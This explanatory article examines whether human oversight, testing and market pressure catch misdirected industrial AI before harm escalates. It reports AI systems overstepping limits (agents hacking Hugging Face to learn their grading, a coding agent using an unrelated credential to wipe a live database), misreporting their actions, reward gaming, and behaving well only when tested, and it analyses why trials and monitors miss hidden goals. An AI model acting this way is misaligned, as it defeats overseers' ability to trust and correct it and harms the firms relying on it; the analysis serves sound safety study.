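# Whether human oversight of industrial AI systems catches misdirected behaviour before it escalates

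## The argument that a faulty AI would be noticed and switched off

The paperclip factory is the best-known thought experiment about the risks of AI. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) imagined a machine far more intelligent than any person, whose top goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Because the goal has no stopping point, the machine turns the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip plants, and it resists anyone who tries to change the goal. Bostrom thought well-meaning programmers could cause this by making a mistake when designing the goal.

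According to the Alignment Forum wiki entry *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, many readers took the thought experiment to be about an owner who gives the wrong order. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI-risk writer whom the entry credits with the idea, has said he meant that people give the machine one goal and its internal processes settle on another. A supervisor can reread a bad order, but can detect a goal that formed inside the system only from the system's behaviour.

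Ordering fewer paperclips doesn't obviously help either. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of a chapter from Bostrom's later book, describes an agent that must make only ten. Once it has apparently made them, it can always spend more resources on becoming surer that there are ten. Setting a deadline helps more than limiting the number, because checking after the deadline can't change the result.

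The common reply is that a factory's owner would notice the waste. The owner of a paperclip factory pays for the steel and electricity, and has customers for only so many paperclips. If an AI bought ten times the steel its orders required, it would run up an alarming bill within a month and unsold boxes would fill the warehouse. Somebody would switch it off long before it expanded onto neighbouring land.

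This argument applies to the stage when a system still runs on its owner's premises and at its owner's expense. It does not apply to the machine Bostrom described, which he supposed could thwart any attempt to stop it. But if people reliably catch faulty systems at the earlier stage, such a machine may never be built. Much therefore depends on oversight, meaning all the ways in which people can observe, judge, correct and stop a system.

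### The objection in full

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the fullest statement of the reply in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They compare AI with electricity and expect it to transform economies over decades, with people and organisations in charge throughout. They do not think that AI is weak or will stay weak, and in a 2026 interview with Persuasion, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan again insisted that they are "not AI skeptics".

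"AI as Normal Technology" argues that testing would rule out a machine like the one in the paperclip scenario, because a system has to perform reliably where less is at stake before anyone lets it take consequential decisions. The paper gives the example of a robot told to get paperclips from the store "as quickly as possible". If the robot ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owner would shut it down and redesign it. The paper adds that poorly controlled AI will be "too error prone to make business sense", and that regulation will reinforce this market pressure. It also argues that people will keep control of the systems that firms deploy.

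That last claim is more careful than it sounds. Narayanan and Kapoor do not want a person to approve every action, because they expect such a person either to become a rubber stamp or to lose out to a competitor who skips the approvals. They rely on a middle range of methods:

- audits, before deployment and at intervals afterwards;
- monitoring, which flags departures from expected behaviour so that a person can step in;
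- fail-safes, which put a malfunctioning system into a safe state;
- circuit breakers, which halt operations when a reading crosses a preset threshold.

They borrow the rule of least privilege from computer security, so that each system gets only the access its task requires, and the idea of making actions reversible from interface design. They predict that a growing share of human jobs will be this sort of work. They point out that even in nuclear reactor control, where some events happen too fast for people, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and leave humans in control of the whole.

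Narayanan and Kapoor also address two objections. The first is deceptive alignment, where a system appears well behaved during tests and early use but turns harmful once it has enough power. They accept that leading models already show some deceptive behaviour, but treat it as an engineering problem in which defenders have the advantage of being able to examine the system's internals. The second is that a system may pursue a score at the expense of its intended purpose, like the agent in a boat-racing game that circled one area endlessly, hitting the same targets for points, and never finished the race. They expect such agents to be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous" in open-ended real settings. They therefore call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is above zero and that research might settle the question.

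A start-up founder once made an older version of this objection in an online forum, based on managers' incentives rather than engineering. The founder argued that firms readily give narrow jobs to machines, because a person can take over again when a burger-flipping machine fails. But a bad strategic decision can cost hundreds of millions, and nobody learns that it was bad until the product has flopped. The directors are then personally accountable for the loss, and the insurer may refuse to pay because management removed itself from the decision. People in that position dread additional risk, so they would let an AI advise them but keep making the decisions themselves.

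Algorithmic trading is a difficult case for this view. Knight Capital, an American brokerage, lost $440 million in less than an hour in 2012 because of a fault in its trading software, so accountable managers had given a machine the power to lose that much money. It is fair to reply that trading firms watch their systems and put separate risk limits around them, but the protection then comes more from the limits than from the managers' caution. Managers could also hand over control gradually, supervising the system closely at first, as they would a junior employee, and widening its duties as their trust grew. Shareholders would probably not consider that reckless.

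The pace of AI adoption may not depend on careful managers. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a direct reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that the most aggressive users set the pace and the most conservative ones matter much less. It cites an untested update to Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, after which Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and produced abusive posts for hours. The company took it down briefly and then put it back. The example supports both sides, because the company skipped the testing but the fault was so obvious that it did switch the chatbot off.

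In 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (programs that pursue a task through many steps without a person directing each one) got onto the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the evaluation was grading them. In AI as Normal Technology's September 2026 essay *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they had been "too confident that companies would take basic control precautions". They also claim some vindication, because the behaviour came to light while such agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces. Dean Ball, a vice-president at OpenAI, was less comfortable. Silicon Prairies' *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* quotes him as writing that the agents had operated "undetected for weeks". These descriptions can both be true,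 since people did notice, but late, and Hugging Face did not know at first who or what had attacked it.

### Which systems, and which faults

Industrial AI covers both the control of physical equipment and the work a company does through software. In the paperclip factory, a plant controller might read the temperature of the furnace that softens the steel wire and adjust the burners every few seconds. A software agent might order the steel, answer suppliers and rewrite the stock-keeping program, using accounts and passwords the firm gives it. The controller can act only through the burners and motors wired to it, while the agent's reach depends on its passwords, and an owner can easily misjudge how much access those give.

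PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses, was using a coding agent for a routine job in a staging environment, a practice area separate from the live system. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. According to Mondaq's *The AI Didn’t Go Rogue. Guardrails Were Never There*, it hit a credential mismatch, took a password from an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the firm's cloud host. That single command wiped the live database and every backup. The deletion took nine seconds, according to headlines.

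The agent was still working competently, unlike a seized bearing or a drifting sensor, but towards something other than what its owner intended. This is misdirected behaviour, and its four kinds look quite different to a person trying to spot them.

The paperclip story relies on **visible waste**. The system uses far more steel, power or computing time than the work needs, and the excess shows up on a meter or an invoice. The objection is most convincing here, at least while the excess is large compared with the bill's normal variation.

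A simple program should be able to flag a **breach of a written limit** by comparing a reading with a number, but someone must first write the limit, and writing it does not enforce it. Engineers call a system's behaviour "out-of-specification" when it goes outside the limits that its designers or operators wrote down. The PocketOS agent later produced a text acknowledging that it had violated its own safety instructions. Mondaq blames the setup around the agent: the password existed only for managing web domains but carried full powers, Railway asked for no confirmation before a deletion, the backups were in the same place as the live data, and the agent's settings did not require a person to approve irreversible steps.

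**A good score without the intended result** is harder to see. Owners often cannot measure what they want directly, so they measure and reward a substitute, called a proxy measure. Suppose the factory tunes its controller to raise the number of paperclips that pass an optical counter. Settings that produce thin, springless clips at high speed would raise the count, so the monitoring screens would show excellent results. The steel bill would look normal as well. The factory would have to learn of the problem from customers whose clips failed to hold paper, and some of them would switch brands without complaining.

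**Observation-dependent behaviour** makes evidence from tests and monitoring unreliable, because the system acts differently when it infers that it is being tested or watched. A controller that stayed within its limits during each quarterly audit but drifted outside them between audits would pass every audit, and each pass would give the owner more reason to relax.

Real cases can mix the kinds. OpenAI's agents crossed the boundaries of their test environment, and they did it to learn about their score.

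### Two filters and a chain

Sorting the faults this way divides the objection into separate claims. Trials should stop a faulty system before it starts work, and cost should make the owner drop it or never buy it. Both of these claims are about which systems a firm uses at all. The rest of the objection is about faults in a system that is already running, which somebody has to catch.

Catching misdirected behaviour takes five steps, together called the detection chain. Something must record the behaviour, such as a log, a meter reading or an invoice. A person or a program must flag that record as odd. A person must then recognise that the cause is a system working towards the wrong goal and not simply a broken meter. Someone with the authority and the means must stop the system. All of this must happen before the damage becomes irreversible. Monitoring covers only the first two steps. At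 PocketOS a log may well have recorded the deletion, but nobody could have acted on it within nine seconds.

Joshua Joseph, chief AI scientist at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, gives a similar list in Harvard Magazine's *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says* when asked why people can't just shut dangerous agents off. They would have to trace the harm to a rogue agent, find the hardware it runs on and whoever is responsible for it, and then have some way of forcing that hardware to shut down. Joseph is describing agents that nobody controls, which are harder to shut down than an AI in a factory, where the owner usually knows where the machine is. Tracing the harm back to the AI can be difficult for a factory owner too.

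A chain of this sort is weaker than its parts. Suppose, purely for the sake of the sum, that each step succeeds 90% of the time, given that the steps before it have succeeded. The chance that all five succeed is the product:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59

If oversight requires five steps to succeed, and each does so 90% of the time, it still misses about 40% of faults. To catch 90% of faults overall, each step would have to succeed about 98% of the time. The overall catch rate also can never exceed the success rate of the weakest step. If one step succeeds 20% of the time and the other four 90%, oversight catches 13% of faults, and making those four perfect would raise that only to 20%.

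The argument that a faulty AI would be noticed is stronger when the owner has several chances to notice, as in a real factory. An accountant reads the power bill, an inspector examines paperclips from the line, and an operator walks past the furnace. Suppose each of these checks has a 50% chance of catching a fault over its full course, independently of the others. The chance that all three miss it is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, so the chance that at least one catches it is 87.5%. A fault that lasts for weeks can also be caught by repeated checks. A daily review with a one-in-ten chance of catching it would have a 96% chance over thirty days, provided that each review is independent of the others and that catching the fault within a month is soon enough.

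Independence is a strong assumption, though. Suppose half of all faults are conspicuous and each channel catches 90% of them, while the other half are obscure and each channel catches 10%. Each channel still catches half of all faults on average, as before. Together, the three catch 99.9% of the conspicuous faults and 27% of the obscure ones, or about 64% overall instead of 87.5%, and almost all the faults they miss are obscure.

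An owner could learn little from that 64%, or even from a record of many caught faults, about whether the next fault would be caught. The accountant is nearly certain to query a tenfold steel order but has almost no chance of noticing paperclips that the counter registers but that don't hold paper. Whether people would notice a faulty AI and switch it off therefore depends on which steps work for that kind of fault.

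## What trials before deployment can and cannot show

A firm that buys an AI controller for its paperclip factory is likely to use staged deployment, giving the system more authority only after it performs acceptably at each step. Its engineers might start by running the controller against a computer model of the furnace. They could then let it read the real sensors while a person still works the burners, and compare its proposed settings with the person's. If the settings mostly agree, the controller might run one furnace on the day shift with an operator standing by, and some months later the whole plant at night.

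AI developers also do this with their own models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable model, in September 2026. For Astra and similar models, OpenAI set up an alignment evaluation (a check on whether a model behaves as its developers intend) that could block even internal use of a model.

Testing in stages takes time, and developers sometimes accept the delay. Narayanan and Kapoor compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Both improved through a loop in which better performance allowed more realistic practice, which improved performance further. AlphaZero needed only a few hours, while the cars needed more than two decades because safety limited how much developers could expand each round of driving. A software agent that orders steel faces much weaker limits, so its owner could give it the company's accounts after a week's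 trial.

### How much a clean record proves

Trials are very good at removing common faults. If a controller spoils one batch of wire in every hundred, its chance of getting through a single batch is 0.99, and its chance of getting through 1,000 independent batches is

0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004

or about one in 23,000. No firm that runs the trials and looks at the wire will put that controller to work. The odds change quickly as the fault gets rarer, though. A controller that spoils one batch in 1,000 has a 37% chance of passing the same trials, and one that spoils one in 10,000 has a 90% chance.

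Statisticians have a shortcut for reading a clean record, called the rule of three. If a system has had no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. To see where the 3 comes from, let p be the true failure rate. The chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^n, and the bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

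A system with a higher failure rate than this would produce a clean record less than one time in twenty.

After 1,000 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. A controller that adjusts the burners every five seconds makes a million adjustments in about 58 days, and at that failure rate about 3,000 of them would be wrong. The true number may well be zero, but 1,000 trials are too few to distinguish zero from 3,000. To lower the bound to one failure per million adjustments, the firm would need three million clean trials, which would take nearly six months at the same pace.

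The factory can tolerate 3,000 wrong adjustments if each one only makes a few metres of wire too soft. The rule counts failures but doesn't measure how serious they are, so an owner also needs some idea of the worst damage one failure could do.

Real trials often prove less than the rule suggests, partly because they are rarely independent. A day's running contains over 17,000 adjustments, but if the furnace heated the same wire in the same weather all day, the day is closer to one trial than to 17,000. Choosing a controller by its trial results also weakens the evidence. Out of a hundred candidates that each fail 0.3% of the time, about five would pass 1,000 trials by luck, and a firm that keeps trying candidates until one passes may well buy one of those five. Repairing a fault and rerunning the same trials weakens the evidence in a similar way, because the engineers have fitted the system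 to those trials.

Testers also have to recognise failures. If they notice only one in ten, 1,000 clean trials give about as much evidence as 100 would with perfect detection, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.3% to 3%. This is a small worry with soft wire, but a larger one when the right answer is disputed. Narayanan and Kapoor give an example from law. A program that sorts legal requests by subject is easy to mark because each request has a right answer. Good lawyers would disagree about the right way to prepare a court filing, yet automating that task would change the profession far more. Owners therefore tend to have the weakest test evidence for the work they would most like to hand over.

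### When the work differs from the test

The rule of three applies only to conditions that the trials included. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed highly accurate when its developer, the American health-software company Epic, validated it, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts.

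One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. In old patient records, this input predicts sepsis very well because doctors prescribe those antibiotics only once they suspect the disease. On a live ward, the hospital wants the warning before then, when the input is still blank. Testing the tool on ten times as many old records would not have exposed the mistake, because those records would also have included prescriptions made after a doctor suspected sepsis.

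Sometimes testers don't think to test a condition. The developers of Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, evidently did not expect conversations to last more than a handful of turns, and it behaved erratically in long ones. Google seems to have released its Gemini image generator without anyone having tried it on historical figures. Both faults look obvious in hindsight, but short conversations would not have revealed Sydney's, however many the testers ran.

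A small gap of this kind can lead to many failures, even in a controller that did very well in trials. Suppose 2% of a controller's work involves a grade of steel that the trials never included, and the controller fails on 10% of that work. It will fail 2,000 times in a million actions, even if, as the trials indicated, it never fails on anything else.

Narayanan and Kapoor draw the fairly hopeful conclusion from such cases that people adopt complex models slowly where mistakes are serious, because they cannot anticipate every condition in which they will use them. They looked at about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour, such as criminal risk and child maltreatment, and found that most still relied on simple statistical techniques that are decades old. They expect auditing to get better at catching mistakes like Epic's, though they say it is not yet good enough. Still, hospitals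 are among the most cautious buyers, and their caution delayed complex models in general but did not keep Epic's tool out.

### A release that trials stopped

In late September 2026, OpenAI called off the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version of its top model, which it had planned for October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model had shown more deceptive behaviour in internal tests than its predecessor, and in some of them gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks it was authorised to perform, without checking back for instructions. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it sometimes turned to outside tools or services even when that could be unsafe.

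The same model had improved at avoiding what OpenAI calls "model laziness", where a model stops short of completing a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that it is difficult to keep an agent inside its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. An owner who judged the two versions only by how many tasks they finished would probably have chosen the one OpenAI rejected.

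Here the filter worked as Narayanan and Kapoor say it should. The faults were common enough to appear in tests, the testers had an earlier model to compare with, and someone had the authority to cancel a launch. Cancelling was also a sacrifice for OpenAI, which Rai reports was expecting to build the model into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. But OpenAI ran the tests and set the standard for passing them itself, and one stopped release doesn't show how many faults such tests miss.

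Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came out after a delay of just under two months. By then OpenAI had also cut off its most capable models' internet access and resumed training them after a brief pause. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better slides, cleaner code, and a score 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra's on a test of multistep professional work, at less than a third of the cost. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested.

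### Systems that behave differently in a test

A model that recognises tests might behave well only in tests. In the system card (safety document) published with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI acknowledges that this awareness limits what its alignment tests show.

A controller can behave differently in trials than in operation without any intent to deceive. If engineers trained the furnace controller in a simulator with noise-free sensor readings, and penalised overheating only there, it might learn to avoid overheating only when the readings are noise-free. It would then pass every simulated trial but overheat the real furnace, where sensor readings are noisy. Engineers could find this fault by adding noise to the simulator, because the controller does nothing to hide it.

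In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom worried about a capable system whose goal differs from its owner's and which can predict how the owner will react to what it does. If it reveals its goal while it is weak, the owner will correct it or switch it off, and it will not achieve the goal. Good behaviour therefore serves almost any goal for as long as the owner can still intervene. Once the system is strong enough that nobody can stop it, it no longer has this reason to behave well. Bostrom called the resulting change in behaviour a "treacherous turn". He also pointed out that the record beforehand could look excellent. Less capable systems would misbehave clumsily and be caught, more capable ones would cause less trouble, and people would conclude that AI gets safer as it gets smarter.

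Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how little a clean record helps against such a system. Let the owner start with a 10% probability that the system has some other goal and is hiding it (the figure is only for the arithmetic). A system of this kind always passes. Let q be the chance that a system without a hidden goal passes all 1,000 trials. After a clean record, the probability of a hidden goal is

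(0.1 × 1) / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × q)

If q is 1, the answer is 10%, the same as the owner's starting estimate. If q is 0.95, because honest systems sometimes have ordinary faults, the answer is 10.5%, so a thousand clean trials should make the owner very slightly more suspicious.

The increase can be larger. Take a hundred candidate systems, of which ten have hidden goals, 45 have plain faults and 45 are sound. If trials remove all the plainly faulty ones, 55 systems remain and ten of those, or 18%, have hidden goals, up from 10%. The owner is still much better off, with ten bad systems in the pool instead of 55, but more trials won't find those ten.

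All of this assumes that the system always conceals its goal. If it slips even rarely, a clean record becomes informative again. The table keeps the 10% starting point and assumes that a system without a hidden goal always passes.

| How often the system slips | Chance of 1,000 clean trials | Probability of a hidden goal after a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 10% |
| Once in 10,000 trials | 0.90 | 9.1% |
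| Once in 1,000 trials | 0.37 | 3.9% |
| Once in 100 trials | 0.00004 | 0.0005% |

The present systems that people know about seem to belong near the bottom of the table. GPT-6.1 Astra misreported its actions often enough for testers to notice, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were bad at hiding their traces. Bostrom's argument implies that systems will move up the table as they become more capable. If he is right, how often misbehaviour is caught today is a poor guide to how often it will be caught later. The change would be hard to see from outside, because fewer systems would also be caught if their behaviour had really improved.

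Narayanan and Kapoor would object that this assumes only the system improves, when defenders can also improve their tools for looking inside it. They are partly right. Suppose a tool that reads a system's internal workings flags 80% of systems with hidden goals and 5% of the rest. If the owner thinks there is a 10% chance that a system has a hidden goal and the tool doesn't flag it, that chance falls to about 2.3%, so the owner would learn more from one reading than from the thousand trials. But the 80% is hard to measure. Researchers need systems that they know have hidden goals, and they mostly have to build those themselves, so the tool may do worse on a system whose hidden goal arose by accident.

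Detection has not improved in every respect. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra has lower monitorability, roughly how well a monitor can tell what the model is doing, than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also monitors for misaligned behaviour whenever Astra uses tools for outside customers, which takes significant computing power. It does this partly as an extra layer of protection, so it evidently does not consider passing the tests sufficient.

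### Whether the AI would hold itself back

Economics offers a different sort of reassurance, which does not depend on anyone catching the system. Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, models a world where a stronger agent can simply take whatever a weaker one has. A paperclip AI starts with no power but can spend resources to get some. With power y it takes everything that people weaker than y own, at a cost of c(y), and is left with

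∫₀^y f(s) ds − c(y)

where f(s) is what a person of strength s owns. More power pays for itself as long as the next person's property, f(y), is worth more than the extra cost of taking it. If that is true all the way up, the AI ends up with everything. Gans calls this the paperclip apocalypse.

Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specialises in gaining power. The paperclip AI now has the same control problem its owner had, because the specialist would meet all three of the conditions by which Gans defines one. It would have different interests from the paperclip AI, it would want more resources than the paperclip AI and everyone no stronger than the paperclip AI hold in total, and it would become the stronger of the two. Since the specialist could take the paperclip AI's steel along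 with everyone else's, the paperclip AI never switches it on.

The argument is clever, but much of it depends on the first assumption. Without it, Gans's model produces the apocalypse whenever power is easy enough to gain. An AI that could improve by running on more computers would need no specialist, and one that could make a stronger copy with exactly the same goal would have no conflict of interest with it. It also seems odd that a machine able to outwit people in every other way could not build a helper it can trust, though perhaps that is a hard problem even for such a machine. Gans says that the model cannot rule out the destruction of humanity, only that it greatly narrows the ways this could happen.

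The argument is of little use to a factory owner in any case, because an agent can delete a company's database or ruin a furnace with the access it already has, without first gaining power.

### Whether catching small failures makes the large one worse

The discussion so far has assumed that catching faults early is good. In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that it might not be. They imagine someone watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, the climber asks the onlooker for chalk. Refusing would be kinder, because the chalk would improve her grip and get her higher without preventing the fall, and a fall from higher up could kill her.

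In their argument AI is the climber, its power is her height and safety measures are the chalk. It has four premises:

- a safety failure will certainly happen at some point;
- the more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the outcome to be;
- with safety measures, we expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails;
- we should not do what we expect to make things worse.

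On this argument, we should not provide the safety measures. By "failure" they mean an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, so a failed trial in a paperclip factory doesn't count as one. The trial counts instead as a safety measure of the kind they oppose if it leads engineers to repair the system and give it more to do. They do not object to safety measures in general. Sterilising a scalpel doesn't make it more dangerous, whereas a safer AI may get more funding and authority.

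GPT-6.1 Astra fits the pattern uncomfortably well. Tests caught a fault, OpenAI held the model back, and within two months it had released one that was more capable than GPT-6 Astra. This doesn't prove the premises, but it shows how tests that successfully catch faults can be part of the process that leads to more capable models.

Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. Optimists deny that failure is certain, because safety may improve faster than danger grows. Having fewer disasters would not be enough, since that only postpones the next one to a time when AI is more powerful. In a made-up example, AI without safety measures fails early and does 2 units of damage, while AI with them does 10 units if it fails later. An optimist who says the measures reduce expected damage must then claim that they give more than an 80% chance of preventing the later failure.

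The paper gives three reasons to doubt that safety can get that good. First, every safety measure depends on fallible people or devices, which limits its reliability. Second, safety gets harder to improve as it approaches perfection, just as hitting a bullseye that covers a tenth of a dartboard is more than ten times as hard as hitting the board, while causing damage requires no aim. Third, if AI's power to protect and its power to harm grow together, chance will eventually put harm ahead for a while, and the later this happens, the worse it will be.

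Other replies accept that a failure will happen and try to limit the damage. The paper supports ordinary measures of this kind, such as an antiviral for a virus that is on its way. It doubts that they could undo a catastrophe, and it points out that softening a failure may also change when it happens. Even making the timing less predictable can increase the expected damage. If damage grows with the square of power, a failure at power level 5 does 25 units of damage, but an even chance of failure at level 1 or level 9 does 41 on average, although the average level is still 5.

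The remaining replies, which the paper calls holism, consider what happens after the first failure. One is that AI may do enough good before the disaster to outweigh it. The paper argues that this is too speculative, because a system that could cure cancer could also create a terrible virus. Another is that disaster is coming whatever anyone does, so people might as well prevent the smaller harms that come first. If a terrorist is going to blow up a village, a town and a city, and you can save only the village, you should save it. This is true even though the first attack will then be the larger one on the town. The paper agrees about the village, but argues that nobody can be so sure of an AI catastrophe, and that preventing the small harms might bring it closer if AI that seems safe attracts more money.

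A third version is that people learn from a serious failure. The authors answer that if their reasoning is right about one climb, it is right about every climb. This seems too quick, because people who learned from the first climb may make the second differently. They might also decide not to climb again, which the authors call somewhat naive but admit they cannot refute.

For industrial AI, the weakest premise is probably the one about certain failure, along with the picture of a climber who only ever goes up. A firm can approve a furnace controller and then leave it on the same furnace for twenty years. The controller's power grows only if someone extends its authority, and the firm can refuse to do that however good the record is. The paper also allows for measures that help with both the climb and the fall, such as handles fixed to the rock, which help the climber get higher but which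 she can also grab on the way down. It concedes that giving her handles could be a great idea.

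## Whether cost and competition discourage waste

A controller that passes its trials must still be profitable to use. Suppose the paperclip factory sells $10 million worth of clips a year and spends $9.5 million making them. If a misdirected controller raises those costs by 5%, the year's profit drops from $500,000 to $25,000. The owner doesn't need to understand AI to see that something is wrong, and has a strong incentive to find the cause. An owner who never looks will lose customers to a rival whose controller works and who can charge less. Competition would then remove careless firms and their wasteful machines, even if nobody ever understood the fault.

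Narayanan and Kapoor use this argument in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute to predict that poorly controlled AI will not make business sense. The argument works best where margins are thin, as they are for paperclips. But an owner who cares about profit removes waste only when that costs less than the waste itself. If the controller wastes $10,000 of electricity a year and an engineer would charge $50,000 to find out why, the owner would need five years to recover the fee and may reasonably leave the problem alone.

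Owners also judge a machine by its overall effect on profit. A controller that wastes 3% of the electricity but saves a tenth of the steel is a bargain, so the owner will probably keep it even after noticing the waste. Competition may not discourage waste either. If every paperclip maker rents the same agent from the same supplier, and the agent uses a twentieth of its computing time on something nobody asked for, they all have the same extra cost and none of them loses customers over it. Competition discourages this waste only when another supplier offers a better agent and buyers can tell that it is better.

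### Self-driving cars and social media

Narayanan and Kapoor support their view by comparing four American developers of self-driving cars as they stood in early 2025. Waymo had put its cars on the road cautiously, had the best safety record and led the market. Cruise had expanded more aggressively, with worse safety results, and was due to shut down that year. Uber, whose test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, had a notoriously lax safety culture and had to sell its self-driving unit. Tesla, which critics have often accused of using its customers as testers, faced lawsuits and scrutiny from regulators, though it was not yet clear how much these would hurt the company. Narayanan and Kapoor think that safety helped cause success in these cases.

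Four companies are a small sample, and Waymo's parent company, Alphabet, could afford to be patient. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the role of regulation as "small but helpful", yet they also say that losing its licence was a big part of why Cruise fell behind. Because that penalty came from a licensing authority rather than from customers, the comparison is good evidence for a market backed by such an authority but weaker evidence for a market alone.

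They offer social media as a contrasting case, in which no company suffered as Cruise did. The algorithms that choose what users see are a kind of AI, and people have blamed them for many social ills. The companies arguably gave safety too little weight, and competition made this worse, because TikTok's success pushed its rivals to fill their feeds with more recommendations.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main explanation is that the harm is hard to attribute. When a car hits somebody, people know which car it was, and its maker's reputation suffers at once. If a country becomes angrier over ten years, researchers still disagree about how much of that came from a feed. People have also had over a century to work out what they expect of cars, and in the early decades they did not think safety was the manufacturer's responsibility.

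Some uses of AI will resemble transport in this respect and others will resemble social media, and one factory can contain both. If an AI furnace controller burns the building down, the owner will know the cause. If an AI purchasing agent gradually starts buying slightly worse steel, complaints might rise by 2%, but a new packing machine or a damp winter could equally explain the increase. The owner bears the full cost of the agent's fault and so has a strong incentive to fix it, but doesn't know what is causing the complaints.

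### A model in which prices restrain the AI

All of this assumes that discipline comes from an owner who can act. Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, considers what would happen if the owner could not. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models a misdirected agent restrained only by market prices and works out when those prices stop restraining it.

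The model economy has many identical firms, each with a fixed amount of AI capacity, which one can think of as computing time. An agent at each firm splits this capacity, A, into a part a for useful work and a part b for an unauthorised task that raises the agent's score. This unauthorised use of the owner's resources is called diversion. A coding agent, for example, might spend time on passing a performance evaluation without delivering working software. The agent's objective combines the firm's expected profit with the score. The owner knows this but cannot enforce how the agent uses the capacity. After the split, the owner hires workers to work with the useful part.

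The agent diverts capacity up to the point where one more unit would add as much to its objective in either use:

m × Π_a = ψ / (b₀ + b)

On the left side, Π_a is the extra profit from one more unit of useful capacity, and m is the fraction of profit the firm can expect to keep, allowing for a possible disaster that hits all firms together. The right side is the extra score from one more diverted unit, where ψ is the weight of the score in the agent's objective, b is the amount already diverted, and b₀ is a constant that sets how quickly the extra score shrinks as diversion grows. If the left side is at least as large as the right when b is zero, the agent diverts nothing.

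When agents across the economy divert capacity, Π_a, the value of the last unit of useful capacity, rises for two reasons. First, useful capacity is scarcer, so each remaining unit is worth more. Second, firms with less useful AI want fewer workers. The number of workers in the model is fixed, so wages fall until firms hire them all again, and cheaper labour makes useful AI more profitable. In Pinter's numerical example, halving useful capacity raises Π_a by 59% at the old wage and by 74% once wages have fallen. Pinter calls this effect price discipline. It discourages further diversion, but output, wages and profits still end up lower.

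The shared disaster works against this restraint. Pinter assumes that a common loss, an event that destroys part of every firm's output, becomes more likely as total diversion grows:

q = 1 − e^(−ξX)

m = 1 − q + ρq

Here q is the probability of the loss, X is total diversion, ξ measures how strongly diversion raises the risk, and ρ is the fraction of output that survives. More diversion raises q and lowers m, so profit counts for less in the agent's objective. The score keeps its full value, because a coding agent that passes an evaluation today gets credit even if the firm's income collapses next month. Diversion at some firms therefore strengthens the incentive to divert at all the others. This feedback would disappear if the disaster reduced the score in the same proportion as profit.

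### One agent and three outcomes

In Pinter's example, each firm has one unit of capacity and b₀ is 0.1. The first sliver of capacity that an agent diverts reduces profit at a rate of 0.2 per unit and raises the score at a rate of ψ/0.1. Zero diversion is therefore an equilibrium as long as ψ is no more than 0.020, meaning that no agent could do better by its own objective if the others didn't change what they were doing. An agent with the wrong objective can still do only useful work, because diverting capacity would reduce profit by more than it raised the score.

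If ψ is 0.023, diverting the first small amount gains 0.23 and costs 0.2, so some diversion is certain. How much depends on what the other agents do, and three different amounts are self-consistent. The diverted shares in the table are Pinter's results, and the other columns come from putting those shares back into the model's formulas.

| Capacity diverted | Probability of the common loss | Share of profit firms can expect to keep | Output before any loss, compared with no diversion |
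|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14% | 86% | 99% |
| 35% | 83% | 18% | 92% |
| 87% | 99% | 2% | 66% |

The middle outcome, 35%, is unstable. If the agents' expectations about total diversion are slightly off and they keep revising them, the expectations settle at 3% or 87% instead. Pinter notes that this is a property of the calculation, and that the model does not describe how a real economy would move between the low and high outcomes. Without the risk of a common loss, there would be one equilibrium, at about 1.4%. With the risk included and ψ above about 0.0272, only the high-diversion outcome remains.

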